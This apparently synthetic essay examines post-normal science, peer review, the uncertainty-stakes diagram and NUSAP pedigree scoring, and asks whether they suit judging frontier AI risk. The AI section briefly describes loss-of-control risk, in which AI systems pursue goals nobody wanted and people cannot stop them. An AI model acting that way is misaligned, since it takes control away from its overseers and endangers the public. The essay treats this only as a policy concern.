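# Post-normal science and extended peer communities as a model for judging AI risk

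## Peer review, normal science and the dispute over AI risk

Post-normal science is an account of how science should inform policy when facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, the philosophers of science who developed it in the 1980s and early 1990s, argue that specialists alone cannot vouch for the quality of the evidence in such cases. They argue that an "extended peer community" should check it, meaning everyone with a stake in the issue who is willing to take part in the dialogue.

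Post-normal science is obviously relevant to judging the risks of advanced AI, because experts disagree about how dangerous the technology is, nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the matter, and governments and companies make decisions in the meantime. Whether the idea fits AI is less clear. *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) draws most of its examples from environmental problems like sea-level rise, species extinction and industrial pollution, and does not mention AI. Other people applied the idea to AI much later, and they need a separate argument for doing so.

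### The authors and their problems

Both men came to the philosophy of science from mathematics. Ravetz, born in Philadelphia in 1929, earned a doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge and in 1957 moved to the University of Leeds, where he helped set up a centre for the history and philosophy of science. His 1971 book, *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, treats research as a craft. On this view, scientists have no rulebook for deciding when a measurement is good enough. They learn their standards from teachers and colleagues, so the quality of the results depends on the community that maintains those standards. Ravetz thought that the growth of "industrialised science" strained this arrangement, and that science had "created problems that natural science alone cannot solve".

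Ravetz went on to do practical work on risk. In the mid-1970s he was executive secretary of the Council for Science and Society in London and drafted its report on the acceptability of risks. He then sat on the British advisory group that oversaw research on recombinant DNA. Funtowicz had taught mathematics, logic and research methodology in Buenos Aires and left Argentina during the military dictatorship. He came to Leeds as a research fellow in the 1980s and began collaborating with Ravetz there. He later worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre until he retired in 2011, and then at the University of Bergen.

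Funtowicz and Ravetz were at first concerned largely with nuclear and chemical hazards. *Post-Normal Pandemics* (Waltner-Toews, Biggeri and colleagues, 2020), which both men co-wrote, refers to an essay that *The Guardian* printed on 19 May 1986, about three weeks after the Chernobyl reactor accident and less than four months after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The essay had a title stating that disasters "bring the technological wizards to heel".

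Funtowicz and Ravetz wrote that the best available inputs to many studies of industrial risk may be "guesses collected from experts", even though a risk assessment for a reactor or a chemical plant typically ends in a probability, which looks like a finding. They thought it unrealistic to expect two safety engineers to build the same model of a complex installation, or to reach the same conclusion about it. They called hazards "yo-yo risks" when experts' estimates of them rose and fell for years, and suggested dioxin, a toxic industrial contaminant, as an example. Ordinary peer review can do little to check such numbers because of what reviewers look at.

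### What peer review checks

In peer review, experts vet papers and grant proposals from their own field. A journal editor sends a plausible manuscript to a few of these experts, called referees, who are usually unpaid and anonymous to the author. They report on whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow from the results. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Referees seldom repeat the experiment, so they rely on the manuscript, and it takes a specialist to notice omissions.

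Even specialist reviewers miss many errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They removed the authors' names from published reports of randomised trials, inserted nine major errors and sent the altered papers out for review. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine. Clinical trials have unusually explicit standards for conduct and reporting, so referees would probably not do much better on a speculative model of an accident that has never happened.

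Peer review is also younger than many scientists suppose. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, dates the referee system to the nineteenth century and calls the usual story, that Henry Oldenburg invented it in 1665 as first editor of the Royal Society of London's *Philosophical Transactions*, mostly incorrect. In 1831 the polymath William Whewell proposed that two fellows of the Society should publish a signed report on each submission. Whewell and his fellow referee disagreed so sharply about their first paper that they struggled to draft a report both would sign, and the Society eventually kept such reports confidential. In the 1840s and 1850s, referees warned the editor about papers that might discredit the journal, but they were not necessarily expected to judge whether the findings were true. *Nature*'s own staff decided what to publish well into the twentieth century. Ravetz himself repeated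 something close to the Oldenburg story in *Sociology of science* (2012), which dates the whole informal system of peer review, publication and replication to the seventeenth century.

According to Baldwin, peer review changed from an optional editorial convenience to the mark of real science in the United States during the Cold War. Federal spending on research grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and by the 1970s some members of Congress wanted much more control over the grants of the National Science Foundation, a large public funder. At hearings in July 1975, nearly all the witnesses, both scientists and public servants, defended review by colleagues as a crucial part of science. Around the same time, Americans increasingly said "peer review" instead of "refereeing", and the new name implied that only the author's expert peers may judge the work. Baldwin (2026), *In Referees We Trust?*,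 is a book-length treatment of this history.

Restricting judgment to credentialed colleagues was therefore, at least in part, a settlement between scientists and their funders, so a proposal to include other people does not overturn an ancient rule of method. But outsiders would not necessarily catch what referees miss. The *BMJ* trial shows how often expert reviewers failed, but it did not compare them with anyone else.

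### Normal science and the questions outside it

Referees can judge a paper quickly because they and the author mostly agree on what a good one looks like. The classic account of that agreement is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. According to Kuhn, most research is "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles inside a framework that the whole field accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares the researcher to someone doing a crossword, who expects to be able to solve it and already knows what kind of method to use. The framework supplies theories, instruments and values, as well as past solutions that researchers use as the standard for judging new ones. Researchers ignore awkward results or explain them away if they can. The field loses confidence in its framework only when particularly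 troublesome results accumulate, and a revolution may then replace it.

Funtowicz and Ravetz took from Kuhn the observation that in normal science "uncertainties are managed automatically, values are unspoken". A chemist who reports a result at the customary level of statistical confidence does not have to defend the custom. But when the result will decide whether a factory may discharge its waste into a river, somebody has to say whether to treat the discharge as safe until proved dangerous or as dangerous until proved safe. The answer depends on whose harm matters more, which is not a technical question. Funtowicz and Ravetz conceded that peer review has worked well enough where the uncertainties and the outside stakes, the two axes of their diagram, are both low.

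The University of Copenhagen's *Post-Normal Science* notes that the name "post-normal" deliberately inverts Kuhn's term "normal science". The name has caused some confusion. Kuhn's alternative to normal science was revolution, in which one framework displaces another, whereas Funtowicz and Ravetz meant a situation in which puzzle-solving alone cannot settle what to do. In a short online guide, Funtowicz calls normal science "still necessary, but no longer sufficient" in these situations. When a reader commented that the name sounds like a claim to succeed normal science, the reply, apparently from Funtowicz, was that post-normal science does not aspire to become a new paradigm.

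The American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg had already described a related class of questions in *Science and trans-science* (1972). He called questions of fact "trans-scientific" when they can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer them. For instance, directly testing whether 150 millirems of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent would take about eight billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level.

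Funtowicz and Ravetz acknowledged the similarity but distinguished their own class of problems from Weinberg's. They said Weinberg's problems differed from those of applied science only in scale or technical feasibility, so ordinary methods could solve them given enough mice. A larger experiment would not resolve a post-normal problem, because its uncertainties extend to ethics or border on ignorance, or because the parties want incompatible things from the decision.

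This fits the mice but is a little unfair to Weinberg, who also counted questions of scientific value as trans-scientific. He pointed out, too, that nobody can prove that a list of the ways a reactor might fail is complete, a difficulty that has nothing to do with scale. He also wanted the public in the debate. The reply under Funtowicz's guide even calls post-normal science a development of trans-science. The sharper difference seems to be the division of labour. Weinberg would have scientists answer every question that science can answer and pass the rest to adversarial hearings or to politics. Funtowicz and Ravetz bring outsiders into the checking of the scientific part itself, which is more contentious.

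A letter to *Minerva*, the journal that had published Weinberg's essay, argued under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters a good deal for AI, which changes so fast that a question in the second group may become ordinary research within a year or two.

### AI risk at the end of 2026

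A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier developers are the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety claim is a published assertion that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. For example, a developer might announce that its new model gives no meaningful help to a person trying to build a biological weapon. Developers commonly base safety claims on tests they run before release, comparing the results with thresholds they wrote themselves, and they can publish the claims without review by a journal's referees.

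Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI will cause harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. People might cause such harm by misusing a model, for example to make weapons. The other much-discussed route is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody wanted and people can no longer stop them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest expert review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated its advisory panel. A news summary, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, describes the report's view that a risk of loss of control remains and that autonomous systems make it harder for people to step in and limit damage. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, tests before release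 do not always predict how a model will behave in use. In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority. A field that still has to work out how to assess a risk probably lacks the agreed model of a good answer that Kuhn's puzzle-solvers have, so a referee would have little to judge an estimate of that risk against.

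People who know the technology well disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of current AI methods, regard the danger as grave, as do some of the frontier developers' own researchers. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, has long dismissed fears of extinction. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can control it by fairly familiar means. Outsiders have difficulty weighing these positions because much of the evidence lies inside the companies, and CADE reports that developers often keep control of key information. Funtowicz and Ravetz found the same difficulty in industrial research on environmental hazards, where a sponsor's confidentiality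 could turn a technically simple question into a struggle over the public's right to know.

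## The diagram of systems uncertainties and decision stakes, 1983–1993

Technical difficulty alone is a poor guide to the kind of inquiry a problem needs. Funtowicz and Ravetz added a second consideration and plotted both on a diagram. The horizontal axis shows systems uncertainties, or how hard the system is to understand. The vertical axis shows decision stakes, which are the costs, benefits and value commitments that depend on the decision. A problem's position should indicate whether routine research is enough.

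The first version of the diagram dates from 1983 and appeared in print two years later in *Three Types of Risk Assessment* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1985). The paper's references, which give an idea of the disputes behind it, include a comparison of risk assessments for liquefied gas terminals, a survey of expert opinion on rare earthquakes, and two official British reports on industrial hazards around Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. *Snow White and the Wicked Problems of the West* (Farrell, 2010) dates the name "post-normal science" to a 1991 essay.

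### Why two axes

Ravetz (2006) writes in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability* that the original target was probabilistic risk assessment, a method specialists had developed, mainly for civil nuclear power, to calculate the chance of an accident. Its defenders reasoned that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable, so science had proved a plant safe if its calculated risk was that low. The argument lost much of its credibility in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident within months of starting up.

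Risk analysts commonly define risk as probability multiplied by harm. Suppose an accident at a proposed plant would kill a million people, and experts' estimates of its probability range from one in a billion to one in a hundred thousand. The expected number of deaths is then between 0.001 and 10, which is little help in deciding whether to build the plant. Ravetz recalls that analysts had to recognize a category of "zero-infinity" risks, with negligible probability and unacceptable harm, for which the product is indeterminate. The University of Copenhagen's entry describes the diagram's two axes as broader versions of probability and harm that include ignorance and values as well as measurable quantities. In effect, someone using the diagram considers the two factors separately instead of multiplying them.

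Farrell traces the axes back to Ravetz's 1971 book, which distinguished criteria of adequacy (whether the work is right) from criteria of value (whether the problem is worth studying). In ordinary research, a scientist's colleagues apply the criteria of adequacy, and society applies the criteria of value when it decides what to fund. Farrell uses carbon nanotubes as an example of a case where the two have to be applied together. These microscopic tubes seemed to boost the early growth of plants, but researchers still knew rather little about what they do in living things, so nobody could sensibly decide whether to develop them for farming without also judging how reliable the science was.

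### The three zones

Funtowicz and Ravetz divided each axis into three levels. This produces three nested zones, bounded by arcs around the corner where the axes meet.

Applied science fills the innermost band. Its uncertainty is technical because measurements are inexact, and researchers manage this with standard statistics and well-maintained instruments. Its purposes are simple: somebody else wants the result for a straightforward use that need not concern the researcher. Core science, or research done out of curiosity, sits near the corner where the axes meet. By definition it has no outside interests at stake, and its uncertainty is low because scientists seldom take on such a project unless they expect to solve it. Funtowicz and Ravetz made an exception for revolutionary research. Galileo's astronomy belongs far out on both axes because it was highly uncertain and touched on religious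 orthodoxy, even though it had no industrial use.

In the middle band, professional consultancy, the uncertainty is methodological. The practitioner cannot be sure that a theory or a set of data is reliable in the case at hand, so has to use judgment. The practitioner also serves a client whose purposes are too complex to reduce to one well-defined goal. Ravetz (2016), in *Democratizing Science in an Age of Uncertainty*, gives the example of surgeons, who have plenty of science and equipment behind them but know that an operation may bring serious surprises and that a mistake may kill one patient, though not thousands.

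Much of the diagram's persuasiveness came from this middle band, which Ravetz later called a "standard gambit". He and Funtowicz wanted to show that some problems differ in kind from scientific puzzles, so they pointed to surgery as an intermediate case that nobody could deny. Surgery uses science but is not research. A reader who accepts that a serious practice can use science and still follow different rules may then accept another such practice further out on the diagram. The gambit supports adding a third zone, but it does not settle how people should work there.

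Post-normal science is the outermost band. Its uncertainty is epistemological and borders on ignorance: a modeller may have no way to find out whether the model omits something decisive. The three levels of uncertainty also correspond to three parts of NUSAP, Funtowicz and Ravetz's notation for qualifying numbers. They also labelled the epistemological level "ethical", because people may be as unsure about what they owe to future generations or other species as they are about the facts. The stakeholders' purposes conflict. In a longer account, a chapter in von Schomberg's *Science, Politics and Morality* (1993), their suggested paradigm case was the design of a nuclear waste store that must stay secure for ten thousand years.

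The bands are nested because people working in the outer ones still need the inner ones. The chapter in von Schomberg's volume illustrates this with a dam. Its builders need applied research on the site, and a professional has to find a compromise between water storage, hydroelectric power, flood control, irrigation and leisure. But if the reservoir will flood people's homes, farms and religious monuments, or the dam may cause local earthquakes, no professional's brief covers the whole decision. Research continues, but a broader community sets its problems and judges its answers.

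### Error costs and the burden of proof

A statistical test can raise a false alarm or miss a real effect. With a fixed amount of data, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other, so somebody has to decide how bad each would be. The chapter in von Schomberg's volume uses the example of checking a large shipment for defective items. A bad apple spoils its barrel, but a defective landmine can destroy the whole neighbourhood, so an inspector should reject landmines on much weaker evidence than apples, even though the mathematics of sampling is the same.

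In applied science, researchers follow the customary confidence level. In professional consultancy, an error may end a career. Practitioners may calculate the risk, but Funtowicz and Ravetz thought they mostly have to rely on judgment, and in a legal setting must also consider the burden of proof. Courts in the English tradition, for instance, treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. The Black inquiry, which investigated childhood leukaemia near the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant in England, applied the Scottish verdict of "not proven" to the possible cause.

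Funtowicz and Ravetz gave no separate procedure for weighing false alarms against missed hazards in post-normal science, but their scheme fairly clearly implies that the affected parties have to debate it. A surgeon can ask the patient which mistake would be worse, and a court can rely on its tradition. When purposes conflict, the people harmed by a false alarm (a factory's workers, say) are often not the people harmed by a missed hazard, and there is no single client to rank the two errors. The parties then have to argue, as part of the inquiry, about whether a lack of evidence of harm counts as evidence that there is no harm.

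### Sea level, lead and dioxin

Sea-level rise was the fullest example in the 1993 article. Forecasters had to trace the effects of human activity through the biosphere and the climate to the sea, with delays and interactions along the way. Funtowicz and Ravetz called every step "uncertain in the extreme". But planners could not wait for better forecasts, because moving people and rebuilding cities takes a long time, and the water would probably come in increasingly destructive floods instead of rising gradually. They thought a government that demanded sacrifices in the name of scientific certainty would surely fail. The public would have to agree, and would do so mainly because of its values. They therefore described the forecasts as "soft" and the value commitments as "hard", the reverse of the usual description, and suggested swapping the diagram's axes in such cases so that values became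 the independent variable.

The reversal is slightly misleading because a "hard" fact is one that is well established, while a "hard" commitment is one that people will not give up. Residents' determination to stay in their town may decide whether an evacuation plan works, but engineers still need the soft forecast to work out how high to build the sea wall, and a better forecast would help them. The example better supports the narrower point that a policy can fail for lack of agreement, however good the forecast.

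An issue can also move on the diagram. In their chapter for von Schomberg, Funtowicz and Ravetz described how this typically happens. When somebody first reports a hazard, the evidence is anecdotal and the theory speculative, but the interested parties already sound completely certain. The argument prompts research, positions become clearer, and the terms of the debate shift without anyone having to admit a mistake. As facts come in, the issue moves inwards, towards professional consultancy. Funtowicz and Ravetz gave the example of lead in petrol, where the parties eventually agreed that the hazards were unacceptable.

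Lead only partly fits this description, since they also wrote that the consensus formed without conclusive environmental or epidemiological information. The uncertainty had apparently not fallen far. It seems more likely that people came to agree on who should bear the burden of proof. If so, the issue moved down the diagram more than to the left.

Dioxin, which Funtowicz and Ravetz called a "yo-yo risk", did not settle in this way. They thought that policymakers in such cases should start from the uncertainty and give up the illusion that the latest research had finally shown the substance to be safe or dangerous. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to know in advance when to follow it. Funtowicz and Ravetz did not identify anything about lead or dioxin that would have shown an early observer which would settle.

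### Either condition or all four

The diagram's outer band is less clearly defined than it looks, because the 1993 article gives two different criteria for which problems belong there. Funtowicz and Ravetz begin by stating that post-normal science is appropriate "when either attribute is high", meaning systems uncertainties or decision stakes. A few pages later, they give their well-known formula, which requires uncertain facts, disputed values, high stakes and urgent decisions all at once, so far fewer problems qualify.

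Funtowicz and Ravetz's examples in von Schomberg's volume show the gap between the either-or rule and the formula. For high stakes with little uncertainty, they cited disasters such as the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of *Challenger* and the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Inquiries often found that people had known about the physical causes and the bad management well beforehand. These cases qualify under the either-or rule but not under the formula, because the facts were not very uncertain. For high uncertainty with low stakes, they chose cosmology, where data are sparse and amateurs, philosophers and even theologians join the experts in debate. Cosmology also qualifies under the either-or rule but not under the formula, because it requires no urgent decisions.

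The four conditions do not match the two axes very well either. Uncertain facts belong on the horizontal axis and high stakes on the vertical one. Disputed values appear on both, as ethical uncertainty on the horizontal axis and as conflicting purposes on the vertical one, while urgency appears on neither. Read literally, the curved bands also imply another rule, under which a problem can be post-normal when both scores are only moderate. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 3 and the outer band begins at a distance of 2 from the corner. A problem that scores 1.5 on both axes is about 2.1 from the corner, so it counts as post-normal although neither score is in the top third.

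The reason for the either-or rule was that high stakes breed disputes even where the science is good. Funtowicz and Ravetz pointed out in the same chapter that no scientific argument is logically conclusive, so a party with interests to protect can always find some methodological issue to contest. This shows that routine research will not end such disputes, but not that the research is poor or that outsiders would improve it. For example, the stakes in certifying an airliner are very high, but few passengers would want a public hearing to check the metal-fatigue calculations. They might reasonably want outsiders to check whether managers act on known faults, which is closer to what went wrong in the disasters above.

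The most natural way to reconcile the formula with the either-or rule is to read the formula as describing the typical case and the rule as setting the boundary. The chapter in von Schomberg's volume supports this reading, since there the four conditions hold "typically". Later versions still include both. In the 2016 interview, Ravetz gave the four conditions as the "mantra" of post-normal science and then said that "either or both" of the axes could be high. The University of Copenhagen's entry, which Funtowicz co-wrote, also contains both versions. In his online guide, Funtowicz puts a problem in the realm of normal science when uncertainties "or" stakes are small. By that wording, a problem that is low on one axis and high on the other is both normal and post-normal, so he probably meant "and". Unsurprisingly, Turnpenny, Jones and Lorenzoni (2011), in *Where Now for Post-Normal Science*,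 found the concept attracting quite different definitions and uses.

### Axes without a scale

Even if everyone agreed on one rule, they would still have to decide what counts as high. The chapter in von Schomberg's volume makes "no pretence of quantifying" either factor and offers the bands only as a rough gauge. Funtowicz and Ravetz also declined to map the stakes in detail. They thought it enough that someone could, in principle, identify the dominant elements and characterise the whole issue by them.

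The parties disagree about which elements are dominant. Funtowicz and Ravetz remarked that proponents of a technology typically present an issue as applied science, while opponents stress its uncertainties and ethical side. This makes it circular to use the diagram to decide who may judge the evidence. When specialists place an issue near the corner and critics place it far out, each side has already decided whether specialists are enough or critics should have a say. A frontier developer and its critics could have the same disagreement over a safety claim.

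Funtowicz and Ravetz answered that the diagram is a heuristic and that readers should see it "dynamically". Different aspects of one problem lie in different bands at the same time, and work on one affects the others until the parties reach a resolution. On this view, a dispute about where an issue belongs is a normal early stage, and open debate at least reveals the rival placements. Farrell similarly defends post-normal science as a way to understand conflicts between science and society, not as a programme or a comprehensive theory. Farrell argues that outsiders already review the evidence in these conflicts, as they did during the clean-up of the heavily contaminated German city of Bitterfeld, so the practical question is how to manage the process well.

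In 2006 Ravetz suspected that the diagram was becoming obsolete, because the debates that mattered to him had moved from technological risk to sustainability, and from extreme uncertainty to extreme complexity. But he recognised that many scientists were still working through the earlier problem. Ten years later he reported that scientists wary of deep uncertainty "embrace" the diagram when they meet it, which suggests it is useful for starting a conversation.

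The defence that the diagram is only a heuristic works well when people use the diagram to describe a dispute, since they can see without a scale that an engineer and a villager want different things from a dam. It works less well for the recommendation attached to the outer band, because Funtowicz and Ravetz called a wider peer community "necessary for the effectiveness of science" in dealing with global environmental problems. A government that wanted to extend this advice to other problems would have to know which ones qualify, and placing a problem on the diagram requires the same judgment that the parties dispute.

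## NUSAP and pedigree matrices, 1990–2005

The two-axis diagram classifies whole issues, such as a dam or a pollutant. Funtowicz and Ravetz used a notation called NUSAP to show the quality of a single number. They set it out in their 1990 book, *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, and its name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree.

The notation is for people who have to report figures they know are shaky, such as a scientist telling a government that the chance of a serious accident is one in a million. If the scientist lists every caveat, lay readers will give up, but leaving the caveats out makes the figure look more certain than it is. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, called this a "communications trap". They thought ordinary statistics only partly solved the problem, because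 statisticians generally start from a probability distribution without asking how well anyone knows it.

### The five parts

The numeral is usually an ordinary number, but it can be an expression like "a million", which is rarely meant to be exact to the nearest unit. The unit can include a date, as in 1983 dollars. The other three parts match the three levels of uncertainty on the diagram's horizontal axis.

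Spread expresses inexactness through an error bar, given as a plus-or-minus figure, a percentage or a factor. Assessment expresses unreliability, or how far to trust the figure and its error bar. An engineer who calls a safety estimate "conservative by a factor of ten" is giving an assessment, and so is a forecaster who labels a scenario "optimistic".

Costanza and colleagues explained the difference between spread and assessment using the example of a marksman whose gun has a faulty sight. The shots land close together but far from the bullseye, so the spread is small but the reliability is poor. Anyone at a shooting range can see the bullseye, but scientists usually cannot see the true value, so they have to judge reliability from experience with the method.

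Pedigree describes how people produced the number, and it corresponds to the border with ignorance. People cannot list what they do not know, but they can often say what kind of knowledge is missing. For example, if a forecast comes from a computer model that approximates the causes, nobody has a theory good enough to derive it. If the model's inputs are calculated, nobody has measured them directly. A low pedigree score records these gaps.

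### A warming forecast in NUSAP form

Funtowicz and Ravetz, in *Indicators*, rewrote a forecast by the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation. The institute had predicted that the average temperature of the earth would rise by between 1.6 °C and 4.5 °C over about 40 years, and the journal *Nature* had criticised the prediction in 1987. In full NUSAP form, it became:

3 : °C, 2030 : ±50% : Low : (2,2,3,1)

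The first three parts restate the original range, since 3 °C plus or minus 50% is 1.5 °C to 4.5 °C. The four pedigree scores, each out of 4, are for theory, data, acceptance by peers and consensus in the field. Theory got a 2 because researchers had computational models but no adequate theory of how carbon dioxide affects temperature. Data also got a 2 because the inputs were mostly calculated values. Peer acceptance got a 3 because the critic in *Nature* had attacked the policy implications more than the figure. Consensus got a 1 because the field was too young to have even competing schools.

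Funtowicz and Ravetz based the "Low" instead on how useful the forecast was. They thought that even a more certain forecast would have been ineffective while so little was known about the policy options.

Costanza and colleagues later rescored the same forecast. They merged the two social criteria into one, scored the forecast (2,2,2), and replaced "Low" with a grade of 0.5, which is the sum of the scores divided by the maximum possible, 12. The original four scores also give 0.5 by this method, so the two ratings of the evidence hardly differ. But "Low" was a separate judgment, while the new grade is calculated from the pedigree scores and adds no information to them. It also leaves out the earlier point about usefulness to policymakers.

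### From scores to strength

Different kinds of information need different pedigree criteria. Dutch researchers, who did much of the practical work on NUSAP, used four criteria for pollution data. The table condenses the version in RIVM/MNP (2004), a catalogue of uncertainty tools from the Dutch public health and environment institute and its environmental assessment agency.

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
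|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure of the quantity | Controlled experiments, large direct samples | Best practice in an established discipline | Against independent measurements of the same variable |
| 3 | Good fit | Field data, small direct samples | Reliable and commonly accepted | Against independent measurements of a closely related variable |
| 2 | Well correlated, but not the same thing | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, with limited consensus | Against measurements that are not independent |
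| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses, rules of thumb | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak and indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

*What do I make of your Latinorum* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) suggests applying these criteria to an estimate of the northern hemisphere's temperature in 1300. Thermometers did not exist then, so researchers infer the temperature from evidence such as the size of tree rings. The proxy score depends on how closely tree rings follow temperature, and the validation score depends on whether anyone has compared the result with independent evidence.

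To get an input's strength, add up its scores and divide by the highest possible total. With four criteria the formula is:

strength = (proxy + empirical basis + method + validation) / 16

This is the same as dividing the mean score by 4. An input with scores of 3, 4, 4 and 2 has a strength of 13/16, or about 0.8.

The diagnostic diagram plots each input's influence on the result (vertical axis) against its strength (horizontal axis). Both measures are needed because a weak guess is harmless if the result would be much the same whatever the true value. An input with a large spread is less worrying if its pedigree is strong, because the spread then probably reflects real variation in the world. The strength axis runs from 1 on the left to 0 on the right, so the inputs with high influence and low strength are at the top right. Researchers call this area the "danger zone", though it has no sharp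 boundary.

### Dutch paint emissions

The Dutch government monitors air pollution from the volatile organic compounds (VOCs) that evaporate as paint dries. The annual figure comes from a simple calculation with 14 parameters, including sales statistics from an association of paint producers, official import statistics, and guesses about the amount of thinner that painters add. *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment* describes how van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues used NUSAP to examine this calculation.

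The researchers interviewed experts, first warning them about common biases like overconfidence. Each expert discussed the strengths and weaknesses of an input, scored it on the four criteria, and then gave a probability distribution for its value. The researchers repeatedly drew values from these distributions and recalculated total emissions each time. For 1998 the total was 52,000 tonnes, and 95 per cent of the results were within about 15 per cent of it.

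The pedigree scores were much more uneven than the reassuring 15 per cent error bar suggests. The volume of imported paint had a strength of 0.8. The assumed percentage of VOCs in that paint scored 1, 2, 1.5 and 0, which gives 4.5/16, or about 0.3. It also had enough influence on the result to be the most problematic input in the diagnostic diagram. An agency with money for one more study would do better to test the VOC content of some imported paint than to re-estimate the volume imported.

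### The TIMER energy model

TIMER, a Dutch computer model of the world's energy system, was a harder test. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had used it in developing scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues examined one of these scenarios, B1, in *Uncertainty management in complex models* (2002).

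The researchers first varied the model's 300 input variables between 50% and 150% of their usual values. Their method can detect when one variable's influence depends on the values of others. About a third of the inputs had a substantial effect on projected carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers used these results and an interview with one of the modellers to select 39 parameters, which they grouped into 18 clusters.

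In June 2001, 19 experts in energy and uncertainty assessment met in the Dutch village of Loosdrecht to score the parameters. They worked in three groups and added theoretical understanding to the usual four criteria. Each group discussed a parameter together, but its members scored it individually. They also judged how "value-laden" each parameter was, meaning how much an estimate of it would depend on the estimator's preferences, optimism or political strategy.

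Three parameters came close to the danger zone. One was structural change, or how economies shift between activities that need more or less energy. TIMER represented it in a highly idealised way, with little theory or data behind it. Another was the B1 population scenario, which experts thought slightly better founded. The third was the rate at which energy efficiency improves regardless of prices, where there was little data to test the theory.

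These results make sense, but the vertical axis has a weakness. Because every input is varied by the same percentage, it shows how strongly the model responds to each input, not how uncertain that input is. Demographers may be much surer that a population projection is off by less than 50% than economists are about a rate of technical improvement. The paint study handled this better because experts gave a separate distribution for each input.

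The two axes are also less independent than they appear on the diagram. A parameter's measured influence depends on how the model represents it, and a weak parameter may be badly represented. Van der Sluijs and colleagues gave the example of the nuclear depletion multiplier, which had very low strength and moderate influence. With better knowledge, modellers might represent it differently and find that its influence is higher or lower. Low measured influence is therefore less reassuring for a parameter with a poor pedigree.

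### Value-laden assumptions and the framing of the question

The paint and TIMER studies mostly involved grading inputs. Many of the most important choices in a policy study are assumptions rather than numerical inputs, so the Dutch researchers extended the method to cover them.

One application was to the National Environmental Outlook, a regular Dutch assessment that runs models in chains, each feeding its output into the next. The researchers worked backwards through the calculations for two indicators, listing 23 assumptions behind the projected change in the growing season and 24 behind the projected deaths and hospital admissions from ozone. Experts then scored the most important assumptions from 0 to 2 on criteria such as plausibility, whether others would assume the same, and whether the analyst's own interests might affect the choice. For the growing season, the weakest links included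 the choice of climate model and the assumption that the economic and emissions scenarios were suitable.

Testing the influence of these assumptions properly would often have meant building a new model, so the experts estimated their influence too. Both axes of the analysis therefore came from the same people. The experts also judged whether stakeholders would make the same assumption, which was one of the criteria. Asking experts is an odd way to find out what stakeholders think, especially in a method that RIVM/MNP recommended to support extended peer review.

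A later case shows how the framing of a question can matter more than the numbers. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The government then asked its public health institute how large the risk would be if the power lines caused the disease. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110 in the country. According to Saltelli and colleagues, later researchers found 35 assumptions behind this estimate, and those with the greatest expected influence also had the lowest pedigree.

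The most important assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The government had put this into the question, so the institute did nothing wrong by assuming it. But someone who reads only "0.4 to 0.5 cases" will probably think the range covers the main uncertainty, when the true number may be zero. A pedigree score for the assumption shows this, which no error bar on the conditional estimate would.

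### Disagreement between experts

Pedigree scores are judgments, and experts differ. In the TIMER workshop, scores varied less within groups than between them, sometimes much less. This suggests that people who had just discussed a parameter influenced each other's scores. If only one group had met, its agreement would have looked like evidence that the score was reliable.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues interpreted the remaining disagreement as a sign of deeper ignorance about the parameter. They considered whether some participants did not know enough to judge, but found that specialists, and people who rated themselves as competent on the parameters, also disagreed with each other. This gives their interpretation some support, although self-rated competence is a weak check and experts may also have understood the scale differently.

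The researchers handled disagreement sensibly when they presented the results. In its online guidance, PBL, the present Dutch environmental assessment agency, recommends a "kite diagram" with one axis for each criterion. The experts' lowest scores mark out a green area, their highest scores mark out an amber band around it, and the rest is red. A wide amber band shows that the experts disagreed, which an average would conceal.

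### The trouble with averages

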